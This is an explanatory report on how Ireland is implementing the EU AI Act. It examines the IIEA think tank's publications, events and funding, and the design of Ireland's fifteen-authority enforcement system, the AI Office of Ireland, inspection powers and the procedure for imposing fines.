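# The Institute of International and European Affairs on Ireland's Implementation of the EU AI Act

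## What is the IIEA, and what does the AI Act leave for Ireland to decide?

The Institute of International and European Affairs (IIEA) is a Dublin think tank that publishes research and hosts talks on European and international policy as it affects Ireland. It has followed EU plans to regulate artificial intelligence since the European Commission's 2020 White Paper. Those plans became the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act sets the same rules for the whole EU, but member states must supply most of the people who enforce them. Ireland's choices about enforcement have drawn more attention than its size would suggest because several of the largest technology firms run their European business from Dublin.

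### The institute

The IIEA officially launched on 23 April 1991, according to its *Statement of Strategy 2026-2030*, published in September 2026. It focused mainly on European integration in its early years, but its remit later widened, and by 2015 it had added "International" to its name. The IIEA describes its aim as providing a forum where people interested in EU and international affairs can debate and compare policy options. It is a small not-for-profit body with charitable status. On Think Tanks' directory entry, *Institute of International and European Affairs*, puts its staff at 21 in 2025, down from 29 the year before. Its output is large for its size, with 158 events and 46 publications across 16 policy areas, according to its *Annual Report 2024*.

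The Commission gives the institute an operating grant, and Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs is its main project funder. Members and sponsors provide further income. Its partners and project supporters in 2024 included Amazon, Apple and the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment, which now handles AI regulation in Ireland under a slightly different name. The list of supporters gives no sums and does not link either company to a particular project, so it does not show that they paid for work on AI. Still, the institute has financial links to the department that designed Ireland's enforcement system and to companies with a stake in how EU digital law works.

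It is harder to judge how much influence such money buys. The IIEA divides its output into grant-aided work, sponsored work and work generated by its own staff and groups. For the first two, it has an agreement with the funder "as to content". That need not give the funder a say over the conclusions, but it does give readers of a sponsored series reason to ask who chose the question. The institute's strategy, which drew on stakeholder interviews by the research agency Amárach, lists among its challenges a perception that the institute is "overly linked to government, overly linked to corporate interests". In response, the institute promises a code of conduct for staff and volunteers and more in-house work without sponsors.

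Membership is open to individuals and organisations. Members attend keynote talks and smaller roundtables, and some join lunches before events under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear without revealing who said it. Part of the exchange is therefore not on the public record. On its *Become a Member* page, the IIEA offers to devise conferences with corporate members, and in its strategy it invites members to sponsor work on a theme important to their sector.

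Expert working groups, partly voluntary, help choose the IIEA's events and papers in their fields. The Digital Future Group covers AI. According to the IIEA's *Digital* page, the group focuses mainly on the regulation that followed from the Commission's promise to make "Europe fit for the digital age", along with 5G, AI, blockchain, digital governance and data protection. The programme has covered platform law, privacy, cybersecurity and consumer rights as well as the AI Act.

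According to the strategy, the institute "does not itself adopt or express any institutional position". It attributes the views in its papers to their authors and the views at its events to the speakers. The IIEA therefore has no position on the AI Act, and this report describes the views of people who have written for it or spoken there.

### The rules that apply everywhere

The AI Act sorts AI by what people use it for. *The EU AI Act and my organisation*, an Irish Department of Enterprise guide for businesses and public bodies, sets out four risk levels.

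The Act prohibits the practices at the top, such as social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union, known as the digital omnibus on AI, amended the Act to also ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. For providers, the ban covers systems meant to produce such material, as well as those that foreseeably do so and lack adequate safeguards.

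High-risk systems are legal but carry the heaviest duties. A system can be classed as high-risk because it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III to the Act, such as hiring or credit scoring. The Act's critics and lawyers usually call these "stand-alone" systems. A system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks and quality, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible.

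Systems in the next tier down have only transparency duties. Chatbot users must know they are dealing with a machine, and synthetic images or text must be marked. All other systems are minimal-risk and face no extra obligations under the risk categories. The guide places most AI systems in this category.

Because the risk level depends on the use, the same software can fall under several levels. A company that uses a text generator to draft advertisements has few obligations under the Act, while one that uses it to rank job applicants is running a high-risk system. General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, fit this scheme badly because they have no single use. The Act covers them in a separate chapter, and the European AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises their providers.

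### Why a directly applicable law needs an Irish statute

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so unlike a directive, it binds people and companies without a national law to put it into effect. A firm in Cork may not operate a social scoring system, whatever the Irish parliament does. But the prohibition alone does not give Irish officials the right to enter the firm's offices, and it does not determine which body hears the case or how the firm can appeal.

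The Act leaves those matters to the member states. In the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, Article 99(1) requires each state to lay down rules on penalties and other enforcement measures, which may include fines, warnings and non-monetary measures. The penalties must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive".

Ireland did this with the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026, which came into operation on 31 July 2026. The Institute of Directors Ireland's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a briefing written with the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes what the statute adds. Officers of the Irish regulators can enter and search premises and seize documents. They can serve contravention and prohibition notices, and their regulator can refer a case for adjudication, which may end in a fine. The statute creates criminal offences, some of which apply to individual directors and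 managers. It also set up the AI Office of Ireland to coordinate the regulators.

### What Article 70 requires

Article 70 of the AI Act requires Ireland, like every member state, to name at least two kinds of AI regulator, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 70* page. There must be at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority. Both must act independently and impartially, and a single public body may do both jobs.

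A notifying authority approves and oversees "notified bodies", independent organisations that assess some high-risk systems before they go on sale. A market surveillance authority deals with systems already on the market or in use. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page lists these authorities' powers, which include access to a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, the power to request corrections, and penalties. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to a market surveillance authority.

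Each state must also designate a single point of contact for the public, the Commission and other member states. Article 70 requires this contact point to be a market surveillance authority, so a new central office could not fill the role if it only handled liaison.

The article requires authorities to have adequate money, equipment and infrastructure, and enough permanently available staff with an in-depth understanding of AI technology, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, safety risks and technical standards. It does not set a headcount or a budget. States must review their needs every year and report to the Commission every two years, starting from 2 August 2025, on whether the resources are adequate. The Commission passes the reports to the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where member states meet, "for discussion and possible recommendations". This puts little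 pressure on a finance ministry. Failing to name an authority at all is more serious, and the Commission may open infringement proceedings over it.

### What Article 77 gives to rights bodies

Some harms from AI fall within the mandate of bodies that do not regulate products, such as equality commissions and data protection authorities. Article 77 of the AI Act gives these bodies access to information but does not make them enforcers of the Act. The Austrian government's guidance page, Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence*, explains that their supervisory powers have to come from national legislation.

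The omnibus changed how this access works, as the old and new wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77* page shows. Under the old text, a rights body could request the documentation on any high-risk system in Annex III and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Under the new text, it makes the request to that authority, which must grant access and, where necessary, obtain the material from the provider or the deployer (the organisation using the system). The right is no longer limited to Annex III, so it covers more systems. If the documents are not enough to establish whether someone has broken fundamental rights law, the body can still ask the authority to organise technical tests of a high-risk system.

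Whether rights bodies gain from the change depends a good deal on the market surveillance authority that stands between them and the company. The authority must act "without undue delay", but the article sets no number of days. If many regulators share market surveillance, a rights body must first work out which one is responsible for the system in question, a step it avoids when one regulator does it all. The omnibus leaves other powers unchanged, so a data protection authority, for example, can still demand information directly from a company under data protection law.

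### What is left to national choice

The AI Act gives states the most freedom in choosing who enforces it. They may appoint "any kind of public entity" to suit their own organisation and needs, according to the European Commission's *Recital 153* page. They can create a single AI regulator or spread the work over existing ones. Ireland chose to spread it, putting sector regulators such as the Central Bank and the Data Protection Commission in charge of AI in their own fields. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a survey of national plans conducted a week before the deadline of 2 August 2025, found that the draft frameworks mostly centralised the notifying task and, like Ireland's, divided market surveillance among several bodies.

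Each state also decides how much money and staff to give its regulators, within the loose terms of Article 70, and sets the procedures for investigations and fines. It must have at least one regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which firms test AI systems under a regulator's guidance, but may run it alone or jointly with other states. Under the omnibus, a state may also permit real-world tests of high-risk AI in products such as machinery, if it first adopts a framework for them and notifies the Commission.

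Ireland cannot alter the risk categories or excuse firms from their duties. Its regulators also cannot supervise every provider established in Dublin, because the amended Act reserves supervision of certain systems, including those built into very large online platforms, for the European AI Office.

### The timetable after the omnibus

The European Parliament approved the omnibus on 16 June 2026, and the Council approved it on 29 June (McCann FitzGerald, *Keeping Pace with the AI Act*, 2026). It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The dates below come from the amended Act and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

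| Date | What applies | Earlier date, if moved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy, the original prohibitions | |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models; deadline for states to name authorities and adopt penalty rules | |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; start of enforcement for the rules already in application | |
| 2 December 2026 | Prohibitions on AI-generated intimate and child abuse material; marking of synthetic content by older systems | 2 August 2026, for the marking duty |
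| 2 August 2027 | At least one regulatory sandbox in operation per state | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 |

Irish guidance does not always match these dates. The Department of Enterprise's guide describes obligations that phase in over 36 months, up to 2027, which was the timetable before the omnibus. Both McCann FitzGerald briefings present the marking duty in Article 50(2) as postponed to 2 December 2026. But the Official Journal text gives the extra four months only to systems already on the market before 2 August 2026, so a provider that launched an image generator in September had to mark its output from the first day.

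Governments contributed to the delay. The omnibus gives two main reasons for postponing the high-risk dates: late technical standards and guidance, and the "delayed establishment of national competent authorities". In a count last updated on 17 June 2026, artificialintelligenceact.eu (2026) classed the position on those authorities as clear in only nine member states, partly clear in twelve and unclear in six, although all 27 had named their fundamental rights bodies. Ireland's penalty rules took effect almost a year after the deadline.

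Because of the postponement, Irish regulators now deal mostly with prohibitions and transparency, and the more technical job of checking high-risk systems begins at the end of 2027. The delay will also have an effect beyond the new dates, because under the amended Article 111 a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. A provider that lawfully sells even one copy of a recruitment tool before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design has changed.

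## What has the IIEA published and hosted on AI regulation and Ireland?

The IIEA has hosted far more on AI than it has published. Its digital page lists ten events with AI in the title but only eleven publications on digital policy of any kind. Only one of those, a brief from April 2020, deals mainly with AI regulation, and it appeared a year before the Commission proposed the AI Act. A paper from November 2025 criticises the EU's wider digital strategy. The page lists no paper on Ireland's competent authorities, the AI Office of Ireland or the refreshed national AI strategy. Such a paper would be within the institute's range, since it has published one on how another EU law, the Digital Services Act, might interact with Ireland's hate crimes bill. Irish questions about AI have come up at its events instead.

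### The 2020 brief on the White Paper

The IIEA's *An Intelligent Trust* came out two months after the Commission's White Paper and has no named author. In the White Paper, the Commission proposed binding rules only for "high-risk" AI. To count as high-risk, an application generally had to be used in a risky sector, such as healthcare or transport, and in a way likely to cause significant harm. A few uses, including recruitment and remote biometric identification, would always count. The new rules would not cover other applications, although firms could volunteer for a quality label.

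The brief welcomes risk-based regulation but calls this version "lacking in nuance". With only two categories, a medium-risk system would carry either all of the duties or none. The sector and use tests could also miss harm that depends on circumstances. For example, the Commission did not regard hospital appointment scheduling as a high-risk use, yet a fault could be serious for critically ill patients who need check-ups. The Commission's definition of risk covered harm to a particular person or company, but not damage to public debate from automated content moderation or targeted advertising.

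High-risk systems would have to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, information for users, technical robustness and human oversight. The brief suggests extending some of these to all AI, such as the duty to train on sufficiently broad data, but says that requiring protection against cyberattack would be too burdensome for low-risk products. It also questions how much a single check before sale can achieve when a system keeps learning afterwards, and how responsibility should be divided between developer and operator.

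Its most original objection concerns situations where some harm is unavoidable, such as emergency medicine or a car about to crash. An AI system might still make fatal mistakes, but fewer than a doctor or driver would. The White Paper had no standard for judging such a system, so developers might hold back a safer tool for fear of liability. Strict rules on human involvement could also lead to harm if they prevented a system from acting when it would do better than a person.

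Legislators later partly addressed the main criticism. The AI Act has four risk levels instead of two, and its transparency duties apply to chatbots that are not high-risk. The brief does not anticipate the Act's chapter on general-purpose models. It notes that national authorities would cooperate in a European structure, but does not discuss which Irish bodies should take part or what they would need.

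### The 2025 paper on digital strategy

In *The Misaligned Compass*, Seamus Allen argues that the EU could invest heavily, complete its single market, cut regulation and create its own technology giants, and still be neither competitive nor sovereign. He criticises an EU agenda that risks favouring "size, scale, and hype" over quality and substance. Allen is the institute's digital policy researcher and previously worked on consumer protection policy at the Central Bank, according to his IIEA profile.

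Allen supports public investment but doubts that the EU will spend the money well. The Commission has pledged €50 billion for InvestAI and €1 billion to spread AI through eleven sectors, despite a record of costly public ventures into overhyped technologies such as the metaverse and blockchain. It also wants 75% of businesses to use AI, cloud computing or big data by 2030, a target that Allen considers arbitrary because it counts adoption whether or not the technology is useful. Allen proposes guidelines that would direct money to projects with real social benefits or lasting value for Europe's technological capabilities, but accepts that some risky research will fail.

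The paper also warns against concentrating on deep learning and large language models, and cites signs of an AI bubble. The doubts it raises about the technology are much less convincing now, because those models improved greatly in 2026. Its criticism of the targets does not depend on those doubts, since even a very capable tool can be the wrong choice for a particular job.

Allen disputes the common view that the fragmentation of the single market explains Europe's weakness. Twenty US states have their own privacy laws, and Chinese provinces protect local firms. South Korea and Taiwan lead the EU in many digital technologies despite their much smaller home markets, and Denmark ranked above the US for digital competitiveness in one 2024 index. These examples show that a large home market is not essential, but they are weaker evidence of how much the EU would gain from a more unified market.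 Allen accepts that it would gain in many areas.

Allen also sees value in letting states try different policies and copy the ones that work, as US states copied California's rules on car pollution. The same reasoning could support letting each member state design its own enforcement system under the AI Act, but Allen discusses neither the Act nor Ireland.

Allen thinks some regulations are needlessly heavy but others help smaller firms compete. One example is the AI Liability Directive, a proposal that the Commission withdrew. Its supporters say it would have protected small businesses from bearing too much liability relative to larger companies. Allen also doubts that European technology giants would be safer than American ones, citing Cambridge Analytica and the spyware company Intellexa as European firms accused of threatening European values. Dependence on one large company is also a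 risk. Nokia once accounted for 20% of Finland's exports, and some blame Nokia's decline for the country's later stagnation.

Allen mainly recommends a digital sovereignty strategy. He defines sovereignty as Europe's capability to enforce its own values and policies in the digital realm, and wants the EU to use the word only where that capability is at risk. It would apply to social media platforms that can influence elections, but might not apply to the lack of a European ChatGPT. The EU could respond to real risks by regulating, using more suppliers or investing in alternatives, possibly including public service social media.

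### Talks on AI law from 2021 to early 2025

The IIEA's event pages list the speakers and the questions the institute chose to ask them, but rarely give dates or report what anyone said. The list of events appears to run from newest to oldest, which gives their rough order.

Dragoș Tudorache, a member of the European Parliament who later helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, was the first to speak on regulating AI, probably in 2021. The institute announced a talk on how regulation could make AI "a global force for good". Robert Troy, then a junior minister, spoke after Ireland launched its national AI strategy in July 2021. According to the IIEA's *Ireland’s AI Strategy*, Troy spoke about how the strategy would ensure a responsible and inclusive approach and how business and society could benefit.

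The institute then invited several speakers to discuss the technology itself. Cathy O'Neil spoke about the risks algorithms pose to equality, and the computer scientists Ernest Davis and Michael Wooldridge spoke about what AI could do and its risks.

The IIEA and IDA Ireland, the state agency that attracts foreign investment, held a joint event on the consequences of AI regulation for business, titled *Artificial Intelligence: The Emerging Regulatory Regime*. It probably took place in 2023, because it appears on the list shortly after a talk marking five years of the EU's data protection law. The IIEA asked the panel about the Act's strengths and weaknesses, effective and economical ways to comply, and what AI meant for Ireland's appeal to foreign investors. Tudorache returned to speak alongside Lucilla Sioli, then the Commission's director for AI and digital industry, and four speakers from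 business. An IDA executive moderated.

Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, spoke next on the Act's implications for European competitiveness. Sioli then gave a webinar on how the Act would work in practice. The IIEA released it as a podcast, *Enforcing the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), on 28 February 2025, when Sioli was director of the European AI Office. The podcast's description emphasises how that office could help regulators cooperate across sectors and member states. This matters for Ireland because it has to coordinate many regulators at home as well as deal with those abroad.

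### "Getting Ireland AI-Ready"

The event that dealt most directly with Ireland's preparations probably took place between March and September 2025. The institute lists it after Sioli's webinar and before the IIEA's event with Vodafone Ireland, *Securing Ireland’s Competitiveness Through Digital Infrastructure* (2025), whose podcast appeared on 23 September.

Niamh Smyth, minister of state for trade promotion, AI and digital transformation, gave the keynote. Troy's earlier post also combined trade promotion with digital policy, but its title did not mention AI. Smyth took over a strategy that a predecessor, Dara Calleary, updated in November 2024, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment.

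The IIEA's *Getting Ireland AI-Ready* opens with the question of whether Ireland is ready for AI. It also raises questions about the opportunities and risks for people and firms, and about how Ireland can use AI safely and in line with fundamental rights and European values. The panel was also to consider how to implement and supervise the AI Act, deal with the speed of technological change, and encourage trustworthy innovation.

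Four panellists discussed these questions. Jean Carberry was the assistant secretary responsible for digital programmes at the Department of Enterprise, which led the government's work on the Act. Trevor Fitzpatrick headed a division for risk analysis and data analytics at the Central Bank, a regulator that would have to apply the law. Noelle Doody ran data and AI at the consultancy Accenture and had also spoken at the IDA event. Dr Harshvardhan Pandit, an assistant professor at Dublin City University, was the only academic. Two of the event's five speakers, Smyth and Carberry, were from the department, which was designing the system under discussion.

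The co-organiser was the Economic Regulators Network (ERN), a group of Irish regulators from different sectors. The institute lists seven members:

- the Central Bank, which supervises financial firms
- Coimisiún na Meán, the media regulator
- ComReg, the communications regulator
- the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission
- the National Transport Authority
- the Commission for Regulation of Utilities
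- the Commission for Aviation Regulation

All but the aviation commission were among the fifteen competent authorities that the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment (2025) announced on 16 September 2025. The co-organisers therefore included many of the bodies whose readiness was in question. But the network does not cover every field that matters under the Act. The Data Protection Commission, which supervises the use of personal data by many of the largest technology firms, is not a member and had nobody on the panel.

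The network had discussed cooperation with the data protection regulator before. The IIEA's *A Balanced Approach to Digital Regulation in Ireland*, another joint event, asked how regulators in different sectors could together create a "cohesive and robust" system. The panel included a deputy data protection commissioner, a ComReg commissioner, a European consumer organisation and an industry group. The member list still included the Broadcasting Authority of Ireland, which Coimisiún na Meán replaced in March 2023, so the regulators were discussing cooperation at least two years before the government announced all fifteen authorities.

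### Events for the Irish presidency

Ireland took over the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU in July 2026, and the institute's events turned to how the country should use it. The IIEA partnered with Apple on *The Irish Presidency’s Digital Policy Priorities*, an event at the company's new Dublin office. Enterprise minister Peter Burke was to give the keynote, followed by a panel of Carberry, the computer scientist Barry O'Sullivan and a representative of an association of technology companies. The suggested topics included the single market and the simplification of EU rules, two policies whose benefits Allen had called overstated. The announcement also mentions values alongside competitiveness.

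The IIEA's *Harnessing AI for Growth and Competitiveness* advertised an event with Microsoft at the company's Brussels office on 30 September 2026, and its emphasis is almost entirely on growth. The discussion was about how the presidency could remove barriers to AI development and deliver the productivity gains envisaged in Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. Sioli was again on the panel, but the announcement includes no question about enforcement, the subject of the webinar nineteen months earlier. Ireland's own enforcement body was two months old by then. According to the Irish Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *International AI Summit*, the government had chosen a similar theme, "Harnessing AI to Revolutionise Europe's Competitiveness", for its international AI summit in Dublin on 14 October.

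The IIEA remained interested in regulation. Its list also includes an event titled *Ensuring Digital Policy Coherence: Achieving Effective Coordination, Cooperation, and Implementation*, apparently from the autumn of 2026, and a later event on consumer rights. The list gives only the title of the coherence event, but that title concerns the same question the ERN had raised years before.

The emphasis gradually moved from trust to compliance and enforcement, and then to growth, though competitiveness was a concern throughout. The 2020 brief raised the risk of falling behind the US and China, and the IDA event covered investment while the Act was still under negotiation. Much of the shift followed the EU's agenda, as the Commission moved from writing the law to applying it and then to simplifying it.

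### Speakers and co-hosts

The panels on AI and the Irish presidency were mostly made up of people from government and business. The table counts everyone named for four events, including keynote speakers and moderators. The Microsoft event was due to have more speakers than those named.

| Event | Co-organiser | Public bodies | Business | Universities and think tanks | Unions, consumer and rights groups |
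|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Emerging Regulatory Regime | IDA Ireland | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Getting Ireland AI-Ready | Economic Regulators Network | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The Irish Presidency's Digital Policy Priorities | Apple | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Harnessing AI for Growth and Competitiveness | Microsoft | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Seventeen of the 20 speakers came from public bodies or business. None came from a trade union, a consumer organisation or a civil liberties group, so nobody was there specifically to represent, for example, job applicants rejected by a hiring system. The institute does invite such groups to discuss other digital subjects. The European Federation of Journalists took part in *Safeguarding Media Pluralism and Independence in the Digital Age*, also a joint event with the ERN, and Euroconsumers was on the panel for *Digital Fairness and the Digital Economy*, which Google supported.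 A lack of contacts is therefore unlikely to explain the absence of such groups from the AI panels.

Co-hosts usually supplied a speaker or moderator. IDA Ireland provided a moderator, the ERN provided a panellist from the Central Bank, and Google, Vodafone and Microsoft each had an executive among the speakers. The exception was Apple, which had no employee listed for the event at its office. Co-hosting may also affect what an event covers. IDA Ireland, which exists to attract investment, co-hosted an event on how AI would affect Ireland's attractiveness to investors. That is a legitimate topic, but a rights organisation would probably have started with a different one.

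The regulators, by contrast, had no product to sell and had good reason to discuss problems they would soon share. But a regulator is badly placed to judge in public whether it has enough staff or powers, and a panel that includes its parent department may not question it closely about this. None of this shows that a co-host controlled what speakers said.

Allen's paper is the best evidence that the institute's researchers can criticise those who support it. Allen acknowledges money from an EU programme but criticises the Commission's strategy. Allen also cites reports that US sanctions led Microsoft to block an International Criminal Court official's account, as an example of the risks of depending on American cloud companies. Ten months later, Microsoft co-organised the Brussels event with the institute.

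## How does Ireland's distributed model work, and can its regulators act together?

The IIEA and the economic regulators had asked at joint events how regulators in different fields could work together. The question became practical in 2026. Ireland now shares enforcement of the AI Act among fifteen existing public bodies, with the AI Office of Ireland to coordinate them. The regulators have strong powers over companies, but Irish law gives the office no express power to settle disagreements between regulators.

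### From eight authorities to fifteen

The Department of Enterprise opened a public consultation in May 2024 on which bodies should apply the AI Act. *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (Lynch and Davis, 2026), written for members of the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, traces the decisions that followed. On 31 October 2024, two days before an EU deadline, Ireland named nine bodies that protect fundamental rights, including the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission and the Ombudsman for Children. On 4 March 2025 the government chose the distributed model to use the expertise of existing regulators, and named eight of them. It agreed on five more in July. The ministers for enterprise and transport brought the total to fifteen, which the department announced on 16 September.

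The legal designations took longer. The Irish Statute Book's *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) Regulations 2025* (2025) covered regulated products, AI in financial services and the systems that Article 74(8) of the AI Act reserves for a data protection authority or an equally independent body, such as systems used in policing, border control and elections. The regulations did not include the five regulators chosen that July, a third of the announced authorities. Those five had no legal designation for most of a year, until the government amended the regulations with the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026).

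The government had limited freedom in designing this model. Article 74 normally gives AI in regulated products to the authorities that already check those products, and AI in financial services to financial supervisors. The government could choose mainly in other areas, such as hiring, education and public services.

The law passed quickly. The General Scheme, an outline of the planned law, appeared on 4 February 2026, and a parliamentary committee held four hearings on it. The full Bill, with 139 sections, appeared on 19 June. The committee had not published its report when Lynch and Davis completed their briefing, the day before the first debate in the Dáil, the lower house. The Dáil finished with the Bill on 30 June, according to the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland (2026), and President Catherine Connolly signed it on 21 July. The law firm Matheson notes in *Irish Artificial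 Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026) that neither house changed the text, which it calls somewhat unusual.

At least one provision soon became redundant. Section 59 requires a rights body to inform the market surveillance authority when it requests documents about a high-risk system. Six days after the signature, the digital omnibus took effect and routed those requests through the authority itself.

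### Who the authorities are

The Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (2026) covers all fifteen bodies, though not in a single list. Eleven regulators share one procedure for fines, and the Central Bank and the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission have their own. The two ministers are notifying authorities. The table shows each body's general field, which can be wider or narrower than its remit under the AI Act.

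| Authority | General field | Procedure for AI Act fines |
|---|---|---|
| Central Bank of Ireland | Financial firms | Its own |
| Competition and Consumer Protection Commission | Competition and consumer protection | Its own |
| Coimisiún na Meán | Broadcasting and online media | Shared, but not yet in force on 31 July 2026 |
| Data Protection Commission | Personal data | Shared, but not yet in force on 31 July 2026 |
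| Commission for Communications Regulation (ComReg) | Telecoms and radio equipment | Shared |
| Commission for Railway Regulation | Railway safety | Shared |
| Commission for Regulation of Utilities | Energy and water | Shared |
| Health and Safety Authority | Safety at work | Shared |
| Health Products Regulatory Authority | Medicines and medical devices | Shared |
| Health Service Executive | Public health services | Shared |
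| Marine Survey Office | Ship safety | Shared |
| National Transport Authority | Public transport | Shared |
| Workplace Relations Commission | Employment rights | Shared |
| Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment | Enterprise and product rules | None |
| Minister for Transport | Transport | None |

The two exceptions in the table come from the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Commencement) Order 2026* (2026). It brought the Irish Act into operation on 31 July 2026 but left Coimisiún na Meán and the Data Protection Commission out of the shared procedure. Until a further order includes them, the two regulators can inspect companies and serve notices under the Irish Act but cannot seek fines under it. The Data Protection Commission can still impose fines under data protection law.

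### The AI Office of Ireland

The office coordinates the regulators, helps them share information, supports joint investigations and gives them access to technical and legal expertise. It also replaces the enterprise minister as Ireland's single point of contact. It keeps a register of prohibited practices and serious incidents. The register must be "secure and accessible", but the Act does not expressly require the office to publish it.

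According to the law firm RPC's *Ireland's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026), the General Scheme would have made the office a market surveillance authority, which a contact point must be. The final Act makes the office the contact point but leaves market surveillance authorities to be designated in separate regulations. Unless those regulations designate the office, Ireland's arrangement would not meet Article 70.

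The office must also promote AI. The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026) quotes the government's hope that it will "drive AI innovation and adoption across Ireland". A body that encourages firms to use AI may find it harder to press regulators to act against those firms. The Act offers some protection. The enterprise minister can direct the office to follow government AI policy, but not in its work on coordination, information sharing, expertise or fines.

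The office has less independence over its funding and staffing. Each year the minister decides how much money to advance to it, with the consent of the minister for public expenditure, and both ministers must agree to its staff numbers. The Act sets no budget or headcount. Freedom of information law covers only records about the general administration of the office's functions, so outsiders may learn little about how it handles a disagreement between regulators.

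The AI Office's first chief executive, Paul Byrne, came from the Medical Council, in a job covering education, innovation and AI. Byrne is also president of an international association of professional regulators, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *First head of Ireland’s AI Office appointed* (2026). This experience is in regulating professions rather than products. Mary Doyle, a former senior civil servant, chairs the board.

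Irish Legal News' *Mary Doyle takes the helm at AI Office of Ireland* (2026) names the other six board members: a law professor, an emeritus professor of computing, an accountant, an official from the Department of Enterprise, and AI executives from Shutterstock and the financial services company Carne. None of the six represents a trade union, consumer organisation or civil liberties group. The same report says all members have five-year terms, but the Act limits three members of the first board to three years and the rest to four.

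The Irish Act says only that the office "may" set up a regulatory sandbox, although the AI Act obliges Ireland to have one. The minister can make regulations on how the office selects and supervises firms. If a test involves personal data, the office must involve the Data Protection Commission. Lynch and Davis point out that the General Scheme mentioned priority access for small firms, which the AI Act requires, but the Bill did not. Firms that want to test a high-risk system on the public without using the sandbox must apply to the relevant market surveillance authority.

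### Inspections and source code

Officers of most of the regulators can use reasonable force to enter business premises, but they need a warrant or the occupier's consent to enter a home. They can also copy data, demand passwords and buy products under a false identity to test them. The Central Bank instead uses its powers under financial services law.

Regulators have more limited access to source code than to documentation and data. Under Article 74(13), they must make a reasoned request for a high-risk system's code, and can do so only if the code is necessary to assess compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. Refusing access is an offence punishable by a class A fine (at most €5,000) or up to six months in prison. The fine would mean little to a large company, but managers who consented to the refusal could also be prosecuted.

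A regulator can stop a breach without waiting for a fine. An officer who suspects a prohibited practice, or a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, can serve a prohibition notice that takes effect immediately. The company has seven working days to appeal to the District Court, but must comply in the meantime unless the court suspends the notice. For breaches of transparency rules and most duties on high-risk systems, an officer can serve a contravention notice, which takes effect only once the time for an appeal has passed or a court has confirmed it.

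### How a fine becomes final

Under the shared procedure for fines, an officer first sends the company a notice of suspected non-compliance and considers its response. If the officer still believes there was a breach, the regulator can agree to refer the case to the AI Office, which assigns an independent adjudicator. The company then has at least 30 working days to make its case. The adjudicator decides on the balance of probabilities whether there was a breach and sets any fine.

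The regulator has 14 working days to adopt the finding or drop the case. If it adopts the finding, the company has 28 working days to appeal to the High Court, which can overturn the finding for a serious error or unfair procedure. No fine takes effect unless the court confirms it, so the regulator must ask for confirmation even if the company does not appeal. The court must then agree unless it finds a fundamental and manifest error of law or a clearly excessive fine, though it can also send the case back in the interests of justice.

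These periods add up to more than three months, not counting the investigation, the adjudicator's deliberation or the court's time. A fine through this procedure was therefore never likely in 2026.

The arrangement for paying adjudicators may be a weakness. The AI Office nominates them and the minister appoints them, but each signs a contract with the regulator that brought the case, so an accused company may question the adjudicator's independence. However, the minister sets the contract terms and the AI Office assigns the case. Fines go to the state, so the regulator gains nothing from a larger penalty.

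Article 99 of the AI Act sets the maximum fines:

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Other listed duties, including those for high-risk systems and transparency | €15 million or 3% |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information given to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |

A Department of Enterprise page gives 1.5% for the lowest tier of fines, but the figure in Article 99 is 1%. The maximum fine is the higher of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover for large companies, and the lower of the two for small and medium-sized ones. For a prohibited practice, a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million, while a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could pay at most €140,000. Ireland has capped fines for public bodies at €1 million.

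### A bank with two AI systems

Suppose an Irish bank uses one AI system to score loan applicants and another to rank job applicants. The AI Act lists both uses as high-risk, so the main duties will apply from December 2027. The bank must then follow the supplier's instructions and assign competent people to oversee each system.

The Central Bank would supervise the loan system, because Article 74(6) makes it responsible for high-risk AI that a financial firm uses in direct connection with its financial services. If the bank let the system reject borrowers without proper human oversight, the Central Bank could investigate the bank and fine it under the Central Bank Act 1942, without involving the AI Office's adjudicators.

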